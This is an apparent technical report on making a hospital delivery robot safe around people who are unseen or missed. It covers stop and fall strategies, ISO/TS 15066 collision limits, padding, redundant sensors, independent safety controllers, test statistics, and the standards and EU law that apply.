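*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, September 2026) describes a system that chooses between two responses to a stop command. If an upright stop looks feasible, the robot attempts it. Otherwise, the robot switches its joints to damping, in which the motors only resist movement, and falls.

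One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed. A second, trained using the robot's height, tilt and speed, estimates how close the robot is to falling. The robot attempts the stop only if both estimates have been favourable in the last five readings, which cover a tenth of a second. The robot already has these readings when the command arrives, so the check causes no delay.

In simulation, the robot stopped successfully in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that began from recorded human movements. The success rate was above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second and was clearly lower between 2 and 3. The corridor robot should do better, because many of these movements were much harder to stop from than carrying a tray.

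A separate simulation tested how well the system chooses between stopping and falling. Of 16,161 stops, 797 would have failed, and the system approved 31 of those. It also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded.

This may be a good trade for the robot, because a damped fall can be gentler than a failed attempt to stay upright, but it is a bad one for somebody standing beside it. The robot would fall 797 times if it always attempted to stop, and about 2,288 times, nearly three times as often, if the system decided. Near people, the threshold should therefore favour trying to stay upright, unless the damped fall is much less dangerous.

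Long and colleagues also ran 150 trials on a real G1, 30 for each of five movements, and triggered the stop near the riskiest moment. The robot failed in 5 of the 90 trials with the three easiest movements and in 28 of the 30 with the hardest. The published figures for the fourth movement contradict each other, giving both one failure in 30 and a failure rate of 50%. The researchers hadn't recorded the robot's posture and inferred the falls from the networks' estimates, so these trials can't independently confirm that the estimates were right.

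### Why a prediction is not a guarantee

A learned monitor is less reliable in situations its training data doesn't cover. When Sun and colleagues tested theirs on floors with more friction, the share of unsafe moments it identified dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. A hospital can't list in advance every surface a robot will walk on, which could be a polished floor, a rubber mat or spilled water.

Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor could satisfy safety integrity level (SIL) 2, a rating on a scale similar to performance levels, because it can identify more than 99% of unsafe moments. At the setting they cite, it identified 99.38% in simulation but raised false alarms in 38% of safe moments.

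SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 demands, but only for a safety function needed at most once a year. For one needed more often, the limit is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. Suppose one in 100 of the corridor robot's 26 stops an hour begins when it can't stop safely, and the monitor misses 0.62% of those moments. There would then be one undetected failure every 620 hours, a rate about 1,600 times the limit. Even a sufficiently accurate monitor would also have to meet SIL 2's requirements for hardware and for the software development process.

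The August Siemens study, which shares three authors with the March paper, is more cautious. It describes such a monitor as a way to reduce the remaining risk, but not as support for certification. This view is better because a monitor can make falls rarer by stopping the robot earlier, but can't keep the robot upright when the balancing software crashes.

Neither system accounts for where people are. The September system doesn't check whether a patient is standing in the way before it triggers a fall.

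### Other ways to come to rest

The corridor robot might stop for a reason other than detecting a person, such as a lost radio connection. If its recogniser has missed a patient standing beside it, what happens to her depends on how the robot comes to rest.

| How the robot comes to rest | What keeps it there | What happens to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled standstill | Power and balancing software | Usually nothing, but the last step may land on her foot, and the robot may fall on her later |
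| Kneeling or sitting, then switching off | Its posture, if it is stable without power | The robot's hips or knees may hit her on the way down |
| Controlled collapse | The floor | The robot may land on her, even if it steers away from people it has recognised |
| Damped joints | The floor | The robot comes down on her, perhaps more slowly, and its weight stays on her |
| Wheeled base with brakes | Its wheels and brakes | The robot stays upright beside her |

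Kneeling or sitting, as Digit 5 is meant to do, can close the fail-passive gap if the robot holds its final posture without power. According to current manuals, robots still need staff to support them during planned shutdowns. AgiBot's *Shutdown Guide* tells operators to seat the company's X2 robot on a stool or platform 35 to 40 centimetres high and support its back while they switch off the motors. UBTECH's *Shutdown Procedure* tells them to fix the standing robot to a frame and lift it before they press the emergency stop. A robot that kneels by itself in a corridor has no such support, and its controller has to keep working until the robot is down.

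In a controlled collapse, the robot moves during the fall to soften the impact. *SafeFall* (2025) combines a network that predicts unavoidable falls with a controller that reduces damage to a G1's sensors, motors and structure. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a 42 kg humanoid to land on padded knees. When they pushed the robot over, the padding reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. A fall that protects the robot could still injure someone nearby, for example if its knees landed on a child.

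A robot can also change the direction of its fall. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) cites earlier work in which a small NAO robot altered its fall to avoid injuring people in front of it. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* advertises "Safe Guided Falling" for larger humanoids, in a system linked to human detection, but gives no test results. Steering a fall away from people still depends on recognising them. If the robot detects a nurse on its left but misses the patient on its right, it may turn away from the nurse and fall on the patient.

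Damping is simpler because the robot doesn't have to locate people. Each motor resists movement more strongly the faster its joint turns, so the legs give way gradually. The Booster T1 humanoid has a button for this, which B-Human's *Handling the Robot* describes as a second emergency button. With too little damping, the robot drops almost as if it were limp, and with too much, its joints barely move and it topples like a pole.

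A wheeled base avoids most of these problems if it has at least three wheels and doesn't have to balance. Its brakes should engage when the power fails. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* warns that the company's four-legged robot can still slide or roll on a slope after its power goes off, and a wheeled robot without brakes could also roll. A wheeled robot can also tip if it brakes too hard. If its centre of mass is 40 centimetres above the floor and 25 centimetres behind its front wheels, it can brake at up to about 6 metres per second squared without tipping, which is enough to stop from 0.5 metres per second in a tenth of a second.

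Wheels are clearly better than legs for carrying trays along a flat corridor. Legs are worth their extra risk only where there are stairs or other obstacles that wheels can't handle. A legged robot should normally stop on its feet, then kneel and switch off once it has confirmed that the space around it is clear. If its balancing software fails while the missed patient is beside it, it can neither stay on its feet nor kneel. Damping might soften the fall, but it wouldn't stop the robot from landing on her.

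## Adding protection that does not need recognition

Designers can limit the corridor robot's speed and weight and soften its surface so that, if it fails to recognise a patient and walks into her, she is likely to suffer only a bruise. They can also add sensors that stop the robot when they detect any object or contact, and a separate controller that enforces the speed limit if the main software fails.

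### How hard a robot may hit someone

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work close to people, limits the force and pressure a robot may exert on 29 regions of the body. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes the same limits in Annex M. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the limits come partly from a University of Mainz study that measured the pressure at which 100 healthy adults began to feel pain. An impact shorter than half a second may reach twice the force allowed for sustained pressure, except on the face and skull.

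To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the person's body tissue. The energy that compresses it is

E = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

Here v is the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other, m_R is the robot's effective mass, and m_H is the effective mass of the body part it hits. A spring of stiffness k stores F² / (2k) when the force on it reaches F. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

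v_max = F_max / √(μ × k)

A heavier robot therefore has to move more slowly.

### The corridor robot's arm and whole body

Suppose the robot's arm weighs 6 kg and holds a 2 kg tray. ISO/TS 15066 estimates effective mass as half the moving mass plus the load, which gives 5 kg. This estimate suits an arm on a fixed base, where the parts near the shoulder hardly move. When the robot walks, all of it moves at about the same speed, so its effective mass is the full 60 kg, including the tray.

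The table applies the formula to both, using the values for the human body that *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces from the specification. The last column assumes that the person is against a wall and can't move back, so μ equals the robot's full mass and the limit for sustained force applies.

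| Body region | Force limit, brief / sustained | Arm, 5 kg | Whole robot, 60 kg | Whole robot, person trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N / 65 N | 0.16 m/s | 0.12 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N / 140 N | 0.84 m/s | 0.36 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N / 140 N | 1.40 m/s | 1.33 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N / 130 N | 0.49 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.07 m/s |

If the robot stands still and moves its arm at 0.5 metres a second, the arm stays within the limit for a chest but is three times too fast for a face.

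At its assumed walking speed of 0.5 metres a second, the whole robot would hit even a chest too hard. Of its 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, 3.0 go into compressing the patient's chest, where the limit is about 1.6. The other 4.5 joules keep the robot and the patient moving together at 0.3 metres a second. A nurse would probably step back, but a patient with a walking frame might fall. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) requires that a collision not knock the operator over, but the force limits don't show how hard a push a frail person can withstand.

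Designers also can't assume that a speed is safe just because it counts as slow under an industrial standard. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* gives the maximum "reduced speed" in ISO 10218 as 0.25 metres a second, which is above the corridor robot's limit for a lower leg.

A collision within the specification's limits can still hurt. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, people began to feel pain below those limits, but the most they could bear was above them. Very few of those who reached their maximum had even minor bruises. This is reassuring for healthy adults, but it is weak evidence that a patient with brittle bones would be safe.

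The formula is also approximate. *Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024) presents force measurements from two robot arms. The measured forces differed by 100%, although the specification predicted the same force for both arms. Developers should therefore measure the force on the actual robot, in the positions where it is likely to hit someone.

Limiting the robot's speed also does not limit how fast a person can walk into it. If a nurse walks into the stationary robot at 1.6 metres a second, the collision exceeds every limit in the table.

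### Padding, edges and feet

Padding acts as a second spring, so the force builds up more gradually. The specification lists the stiffness of a chest as 25 newtons per millimetre. Padding of the same stiffness would halve the combined stiffness and raise the permitted speed for the whole robot from 0.36 to 0.51 metres a second, just enough for it to walk at its normal speed. The padding would have to compress by 11 millimetres.

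Collisions with a person's legs require more padding. Zanella and colleagues explain that the specification counts the person's full body weight in these collisions, because people can't pull away a leg they are standing on. For the robot to walk into a lower leg at 0.5 metres a second, the padding would have to compress by nearly 3 centimetres.

When the robot walks, its feet swing forward faster than the rest of it moves. Each foot moves forward only while it is in the air, which is less than half the time, so it averages more than 1 metre a second during each step. If a swinging leg has an effective mass of 5 kg, the speed limit for hitting somebody's lower leg is about half that, and padding on the robot's chest doesn't soften this impact.

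Hard edges concentrate force on a small area, so designers also have to check the pressure. *Torque-sensorless control of a high-ratio, backdrivable Wolfrom-gearbox for safe human-centered robotics* gives a formula in which the permitted force is the contact area times the pressure limit. The permitted speed is then proportional to the area. Zanella and colleagues suggest, for example, that doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres would allow twice the speed. But DGUV requires robots to meet both the force and pressure limits, because a large, soft surface can still overload deeper tissue. The lower of the two permitted speeds should therefore apply.

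The most dangerous edge on the corridor robot is the edge of its tray. It is 1 metre above the floor, level with a small child's face and not far below a wheelchair user's. DGUV expects workplaces to be laid out so that people's heads stay out of a robot's way. That isn't possible in a hospital corridor, so the tray needs a thick, soft rim.

None of these limits covers a fall, which releases about 500 joules.

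### Sensors that stop for any object

A sensor that stops the robot for any object can't cover the full separation distance of 2.27 metres, or the robot would stop for every parked bed. But for someone who is standing, sitting or lying still, the robot needs a separation of only 0.35 metres plus allowances.

Designers could therefore have a sensor monitor a strip of floor in front of the robot, half a metre long and slightly wider than the robot. The robot would stop for anything there, but could still pass a bed at the side of the corridor. Many of the people whom the recogniser is most likely to keep missing, such as someone lying on the floor or the patient under the grey blanket, hardly move, so the strip would protect them. It would not protect a visitor who steps out of a doorway into the robot's path. The robot would also need a slower way of approaching a table to put down a tray,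 because the table would otherwise trigger the stop.

Several kinds of sensor could monitor the strip, and others react only to touch.

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, usually near the floor. It can detect ankles or wheelchair wheels in the dark, but misses an arm that reaches over the plane. On a walking robot, the plane tilts with the body. A tilt of 2 degrees raises or lowers it by 8 centimetres 2.27 metres away.

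A time-of-flight camera measures how long light takes to return from each point in its view, so it covers a volume instead of a plane. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes SICK's safeVisionary2, which works in the dark and detects people's upper bodies. The camera is certified to PL c, one level below the PL d assumed for the corridor robot.

| Sensor | What it can detect that a camera may miss | What it may miss | Certification |
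|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner | Ankles or a wheelchair in the dark | Anything above or below its plane | Safety models usually reach PL d |
| Time-of-flight camera | An upper body or outstretched arm in the dark | Very dark surfaces; people behind steam | PL c for the safeVisionary2 |
| Radar | Somebody behind steam or under a blanket | People behind metal; people who keep still, if it responds only to movement | Some models reach PL d |
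| Ultrasound | A glass door; dark clothing | Soft fabric, which absorbs sound | Ordinary sensors have none |
| Pressure-sensitive skin | Anyone who touches it | Contact with parts it doesn't cover, such as the tray | Depends on the product |
| Joint torque sensors | A push anywhere along the arm | Light touches, especially while the robot is walking | DGUV asks for PL d on industrial robots |

A certificate applies to a particular product under stated conditions, so buying a radar doesn't automatically provide PL d. The certified sensors have a large advantage over a classifier because their makers can specify the smallest and darkest object the sensors can detect, and a tester can check this without deciding what counts as a person.

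Touch sensors react only after contact, but they don't depend on a clear view. Hoffmann describes robots that detect contact from motor currents, joint torques or sensitive skin. Skin makes it easy to locate the contact, which is otherwise difficult. The robot needs this information to move away from a person instead of pushing harder.

A touch sensor also requires the robot to move slowly. At 0.5 metres a second, with the same reaction time and braking as before, the corridor robot would travel another 35 centimetres after touching someone. At 0.1 metres a second it would travel only 3 centimetres, which thick padding could absorb. A walking robot that has to finish its step before stopping would travel further.

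If someone is trapped anyway, DGUV requires a way for them to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. On a robot that has to balance, the switch should release only the arm, because releasing the legs could make the robot fall on the person.

### Combining a camera and a radar

Suppose the robot's camera misses one person in 1,000 and a radar misses one in 100, and the robot stops if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person in one encounter in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01). At 20 encounters an hour, the robot would miss one person every 5,000 hours on average.

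Suppose that a tenth of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the person. These shared misses occur in 10⁻⁴ of encounters. The other nine-tenths add 0.0009 × 0.01, or about 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. The robot then misses somebody every 460 hours, 11 times as often as it would if the two sensors' misses were independent.

A better radar would hardly help. If it missed only one person in 1,000 apart from the shared cases, the total would fall from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. Developers would do better to look for causes that affect both sensors:

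- A metal linen trolley hides a person from the camera and the radar.
- Both sensors are in the robot's head, and a knock turns them away from the corridor.
- They share a power supply, or a program that combines their signals and can freeze.
- The developers labelled the radar's training data using the camera, so the radar software learned to ignore the people the camera had missed.

Separate cables and power supplies would fix only some of these problems. A radar low on the robot's body would see under some trolleys, and a simple distance rule would need no training data.

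Developers who want fewer false stops may have the robot stop only if both sensors detect a person. Suppose the camera wrongly reports a person for 6 of the 120 objects the robot passes each hour, and the radar does so for 12. The table is based on the assumption that these false reports are independent.

| | Either sensor stops the robot | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| People missed, independent causes | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 |
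| People missed, a tenth of the camera's misses shared | About 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 92 |
| False stops per hour | 17 | 0.6 |

Requiring both sensors to agree before the robot stops nearly eliminates false stops, but the robot then misses 11 times as many people as it would with the camera alone, so adding the second sensor makes it more dangerous. Either sensor should be able to trigger a protective stop on its own.

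With 17 false stops an hour, though, a porter may well switch the protection off. As a compromise, the robot could slow to 0.1 metres a second when one sensor detects somebody and stop when both do. If only one sensor detects the patient, the robot may still touch her, but at a speed below every limit that the earlier table gives for someone who can move back.

### A separate safety controller

A speed limit in the main software gives no protection if that software crashes or fails to apply it. DGUV therefore lets developers count such a limit when they measure contact forces only if it is a safety function. On industrial robots, safety functions must meet PL d and use an architecture in which a single fault doesn't disable the protection.

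A common solution is a second, much simpler computer. On the corridor robot, it would check whether the speed was within the limit, whether the strip ahead was clear and whether the main computer was still sending its regular signal. If any check failed, it would trigger a stop, whatever the main software was doing. Its program would be short, which makes it easier to verify thoroughly than one that recognises people.

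NVIDIA builds such a controller into IGX Thor, the computer that Agility is using for Digit's human detection. The controller's power, clock and connections are separate from those of the main processors, and NVIDIA describes it as capable of SIL 3, one level above SIL 2. The controller should protect against many hardware faults and software crashes, but it can't correct errors in the camera reports it acts on, as NVIDIA's forklift example shows.

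To be independent, a safety controller needs:

- its own power supply and clock
- sensors that report to it directly
- its own measurement of the robot's speed
- a connection to the motors or brakes that the main software can't block
- settings that the main software can't change

Designers can easily lose this independence while trying to save weight or money. For example, one battery may supply both computers. A wheeled robot can have a second set of sensors on its wheels, but a walking robot has to calculate its speed from its joints and tilt. Developers may therefore be tempted to take the speed from the main software. In the Siemens cell, a certified controller sends the stop command through the robot's ordinary onboard computer.

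People can also undo the separation later, for example by raising the speed limit to catch up on deliveries. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings and uses checksums, which are numbers calculated from the settings, to reveal any alteration.

The safety controller can apply the brakes itself on a wheeled robot, but on a walking robot it still relies on the balancing software to carry out the stop.

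### Working without the recogniser

Designers can test whether these protections are adequate by imagining the recogniser switched off. The table lists the corridor robot's options and how long the robot takes to cover 100 metres with each.

| Protection | Time for 100 m | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | No deliveries | The robot may fall on someone |
| Move at 0.1 m/s with padding, a monitored strip and a touch stop | 17 minutes | A nudge may unbalance a frail patient |
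| Move at 0.18 m/s with the same protection | 9 minutes | It is too fast for a collision with an unpadded part at face height |
| Move at 0.5 m/s with the same protection | 3 minutes, plus stops | People may walk into its path |
| Move at 0.5 m/s in a corridor closed to people | 3 minutes | Someone may get in |

A wheeled robot could reasonably move at 0.1 metres a second among staff if measurements confirmed the contact forces. Among frail patients, it should stand still or use a closed corridor until someone has shown that a nudge at that speed doesn't knock them over. A walking robot should take the same precautions even among staff, because its most dangerous failure is a fall, and slowing down doesn't make a fall much gentler.

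Moving at 0.1 metres a second makes each trip five times as long. Zanella and colleagues found a larger difference for a robot arm, the Franka Emika Panda. When the body part at risk is unknown, the robot's speed has to be safe for the face, which means at most 0.15 metres a second, or 0.10 if the person could be trapped. If it were certain that the robot could only hit the arm or torso of someone free to move, it could go more than ten times as fast. The researchers recommend using better perception to adjust the limits, but a limit that rises when software identifies a body part no longer protects people from that software's mistakes.

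The added protection is most useful when it stays on while the recogniser is working. The easier of the corridor robot's two error targets, one miss in 200,000 encounters, is based on the assumption that one miss in 100 injures someone. If padding, the monitored strip and the touch stop reduced this to one in 1,000, the target would relax to one miss in 20,000 encounters. Allowing for misses with shared causes, the camera and radar together miss one person in 9,200, which is still about twice as many as the relaxed target allows.

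## Testing the safeguard and judging the evidence

Suppose the corridor robot meets 1,000 people in a trial and stops for every one of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a recogniser that misses one person in 500 would produce the same result about one time in seven.

### What a test without misses proves

If the recogniser misses a share p of people, and each encounter is independent of the others, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So n encounters without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than

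p = 3 / n

The table applies this rule to the corridor robot's targets, assuming 20 encounters an hour, day and night.

| Target for missed detections | Encounters needed without a miss | Time for one robot | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 20 million (5 × 10⁻⁸) | 60 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| One in 200,000 | 600,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| One in 20,000, if padding, a monitored strip and a touch stop make injuries rarer | 60,000 | 125 days | 30 hours |

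The strictest target needs 3 million hours of testing. The other two look manageable for a company with a fleet, but the table gives only the minimum amount of testing. A recogniser that just meets its target has a 5% chance of passing the test without a miss. To have a 90% chance, its miss rate has to be about 28 times lower than the target. If it misses one person during the test for the middle target, the developers need about 950,000 encounters instead of 600,000.

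The encounters also have to involve enough different people. Suppose 200 members of staff account for all 600,000 encounters, and one person in 1,000 has an appearance that the recogniser always misses. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 has such an appearance. The robot would then pass the test for a miss rate of one in 200,000 but still miss one visitor in 1,000.

Separate limits for different groups require more testing. If one encounter in 20 is with a wheelchair user, as assumed earlier, testing must cover 12 million encounters to include 600,000 with wheelchair users.

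The robot's own log doesn't show when the robot has failed to recognise someone, because a missed patient leaves the same entry as an empty corridor. To find these misses, the developers also need a separate record, such as video from ceiling cameras, and people to review it. If they search the video with similar recognition software instead, it may miss the same patient.

Each new version of the recogniser needs its own test, so a developer who updates the software every month would replace each version long before a three-year test of it was finished.

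### Tests that need fewer encounters

Developers can save much of this work by testing hard cases directly. Suppose one encounter in 200 involves someone crouching or lying down. About 3,000 of 600,000 ordinary encounters would then be of this kind, so developers could stage those 3,000 and skip the rest, provided that the recogniser almost never misses anyone else. They should report the result for each case separately. Even if the recogniser detects 300 crouching people without a miss, its miss rate for them could still be 1%. At one encounter in 200, that would add 5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter, ten times what the middle target allows.

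A list of hard cases is limited to those somebody thought of. The estimate also depends on how common each case is. If one encounter in 50 on a geriatric ward is with someone crouching or lying down, the same recogniser misses four times as many such people.

Simulation can cover many more combinations. Software can place the same patient under 100 kinds of lighting, in 50 postures and behind 20 kinds of trolley, which gives 100,000 scenes without endangering anyone. But all of these scenes show one patient, and the recogniser may respond differently to computer-generated skin, cloth and glare than to real ones. Before relying on the results, developers should stage a few hundred of the scenes in a real corridor and check that the recogniser misses the patient in the same ones. If it misses the patient in 2% of these scenes in the simulator and 6% in the corridor, the simulated miss rate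 is of little use, though the simulator may still help to find hard cases.

In fault injection, testers break something on purpose and watch what the robot does. They unplug a camera, freeze the video, delay the messages to the safety controller or cut the power to one computer. Ding and colleagues did this on a small scale with the radio link in their Siemens cell. Fault injection is the best way to find out whether the robot holds still when it loses a sensor. It can't show whether the recogniser will detect the patient under the grey blanket, because the recogniser can miss her when nothing is broken.

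Trials with dummies test the whole stopping process, from the camera to the standstill. Testers can push a dummy in a wheelchair out of a doorway and measure how much room is left when the robot stops. But a dummy may be easier to recognise than a person because it never bends or turns, or harder because its face is blank. Radar may also receive a different echo from foam than from a body, and developers can tune a robot to the dummy they know the testers will use. It is better to have volunteers walk, crouch and lie down in front of a robot that can't reach them, and to keep the dummies for trials that might end in a collision.

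Once the robot is working in the hospital, the developers can monitor it while other protection limits the harm. It could start at 0.1 metres a second, with padding, a touch stop and the monitored strip of floor. Whenever the strip or the touch stop detects somebody the recogniser hasn't reported, the developers record a miss. This tests the recogniser with real patients and lighting, but records only the misses that the other sensors catch. It also involves the public in the test, so the hospital should agree in advance how many misses will end the trial.

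### A written safety argument

None of these tests is enough alone, so developers combine their results in a safety argument, also called an assurance case. The argument starts with a claim, such as "the robot is acceptably safe in this corridor", and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also states its assumptions, for example that the lights are always on.

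Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson (2026), in *Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product*, show how this works on a small scale. For this bachelor's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, written with the Swedish research institute RISE, they designed a camera that controls a gate to a rotating machine. If the camera identifies an authorised worker, the gate unlocks and the machine switches to a low-energy mode. Despite the title, the system recognises particular faces, which is a different task from detecting whether anybody is there. The dangerous error is also different, because harm follows when the camera wrongly accepts someone rather than when it misses someone.

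They started with a risk assessment, derived the safety functions from it and gave each one a performance level. For the AI, they borrowed methods from ISO 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles. Their safety argument divides the main claim into five narrower claims: that the control logic fails safely, that the model is reliable, that the data are good and traceable, that the testing is adequate, and that they have identified the remaining risks.

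The control logic is sensible. The gate opens only if the model identifies an authorised person with at least 95% confidence. The evidence for the model is much weaker. The dataset contains 1,800 images of three people and an "unknown" category, with about a tenth reserved for testing. The best versions classified about 97.5% of the test images correctly.

The safety requirement is that the model accepts at most 1% of unauthorised people. With 300 images in the "unknown" category, the test set would contain about 30. Even if the model had rejected all 30, the rule of three would only put the upper limit on its acceptance rate at 10%. Supporting the 1% limit would require 300 independent test cases, all rejected, and repeating the training five times doesn't add new people to the test.

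The 1% limit also looks too loose. They assume ten uses a year. If everyone who tried the gate was unauthorised, it would wrongly open about once in ten years, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. Their design gives this function PL c, whose limit is 3 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The two figures measure different things, but as a rough comparison, the camera's rate would be nearly four times the limit. The rate would be lower if most of the people at the gate were authorised.

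Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They point out that the training and test images came from the same small collection, which doesn't represent visitors, children or contractors, and that the model assigns even a stranger one of its known labels. They call the result a conceptual demonstration that nobody could certify.

The thesis is useful mainly because its argument is written down. A reader can trace the claim that the data are good back to a dataset with three people in it, and reject the claim. But the same structure can make weak evidence look stronger than it is, because every box in the diagram is filled. A hospital should have someone outside the company read the argument and look for flaws in it.

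### What the standards ask of a recogniser

No current standard sets an acceptable miss rate for a humanoid's recogniser in a hospital. The table shows what the main standards require.

| Standard | Status | What it asks of a recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13849-1, machine control systems | 2023 edition | A performance level for the whole safety function; nothing specific to AI |
| IEC 61508, functional safety in general | 2010 edition | A safety integrity level (SIL) and careful development; no measure of how well it detects people |
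| IEC 62998-1, sensors that protect people | Draft standard, to replace a 2019 specification | Evidence that it detects stated kinds of object under stated conditions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, AI and functional safety | Published in 2024 | Nothing binding; it gives guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440, AI and functional safety | Planned follow-up to TR 5469 | Requirements for AI in safety functions |
| ISO 13482, service robots | 2014 edition; the new one was awaiting approval in June 2026 | Sensing of people and obstacles that is as reliable as the risk requires |
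| ISO 25785-1, balancing industrial robots | Committee draft | Not settled, and it won't cover hospitals |

IEC 62998-1 is the most useful of these for the corridor robot. The draft, CLC/IEC TC 44's *prEN IEC 62998-1:2026* (2026), covers sensors that distinguish people from other objects and mentions service robots among its uses. According to the draft, the general standards, including ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect what it is meant to detect. National committees had until 1 May 2026 to vote on the draft, and the text may still change.

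Several of the draft's provisions address problems the corridor robot has. The draft treats a response later than the sensor's stated response time as a dangerous failure, so a late detection counts as a miss. It sets minimum probabilities for a correct decision and limits the grade that a combination of two sensors can receive. It includes body measurements for children, and notes that sensors in public places may have to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands. Developers who use simulated tests must verify their models. The draft doesn't cover "proven in use", the argument that a component is safe because it has worked for a long time, so a maker can't rely on the draft to count years of operation as evidence.

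CLC/IEC TC 44 defines a loss of detection capability as a failure to detect something within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies. If those limits include only people who are standing, missing someone on the floor doesn't count. Buyers should check for such exclusions, and the hospital's own risk assessment has to cover them.

TR 5469 sorts AI according to whether developers can apply existing safety standards to it directly, only with additional measures, or not at all. A classifier trained to recognise people probably needs additional measures, such as a simple safety controller that limits the effects of its mistakes. TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. A maker's claim to follow TS 22440 is weak evidence until the maker can cite a published part of it.

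### No standard for a humanoid on a ward

ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 can apply to almost any machine, but the standards for particular kinds of robot do not fully cover the corridor robot's workplace. ISO limits its draft for balancing robots to industrial workplaces with restricted or no public access. ISO refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482, which was not designed around machines that fall over when they lose power.

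The balancing standard isn't due until mid-2028. According to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. ISO has also set up a group on data sets for humanoids. That group may matter more for recognition, because a shared data set showing wheelchair users and people on the floor would let buyers compare how well different makers' robots recognise them.

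In a report from a study group at the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller found more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies and decided against defining "humanoid". They would classify robots by what they can do, how they behave and where they work. On their example mobility scale, a wheeled corridor robot that stays upright without power would be at level 1 and a walking robot at level 3. The walking robot could therefore face stricter tests, even if both looked the same from the waist up.

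The study group rates support for elderly and disabled people as one of the riskiest uses and calls for new standards on care robots. It proposes that ASTM, another standards body, develop test methods while IEEE defines performance measures and ISO sets safety limits. This division of labour is reasonable but so far only a recommendation. Research isn't filling the gap quickly either. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most were about physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity.

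China has moved faster, and its first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people and set up a common simulator, so that different companies' robots can be tested in the same scenes. They also require software to extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy, though this figure doesn't apply to detecting people. It would be far too low for that, since the corridor robot would miss one person an hour. The recommended top speed is the same as the speed assumed for the corridor robot, and at that speed the whole robot would still hit a person's chest too hard.

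### European law between two regimes

Standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. In the European Union, the main law for the corridor robot will be the Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety.

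The AI Act was also going to apply directly to such systems, with duties on data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, until EU Regulation 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026. This regulation exempts machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk systems and requires the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, all of which would help to reveal missed detections.

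That leaves more than 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation may apply without specific duties for AI. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects to this gap, giving the example of a forklift whose AI doesn't recognise a worker and keeps no record that could explain why. EUROGIP partly answers the objection by pointing out that the general safety requirements still apply in full, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. The corridor robot's maker would therefore still have to show that the robot is safe. But the unions are right that a voluntary standard can't oblige a maker to keep records the law doesn't require.

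A recogniser that triggers a protective stop clearly counts as a safety component, because the new definition includes anything intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. It is less clear whether an outside body has to assess it. According to the IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, the treatment of machinery depends heavily on whether its AI is "self-evolving". The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for safety components with self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning. A maker could argue that a classifier doesn't evolve if it stops learning before delivery.

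The argument matters because the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs outside assessment. If regulators accepted the argument, the corridor robot's recogniser might be exempt from both the assessment and the AI duties due in 2028. Freezing the classifier makes it easier to test but no better at recognising the patient under the blanket, so a hospital should ask for an outside assessment either way.

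### What the existing certificates cover

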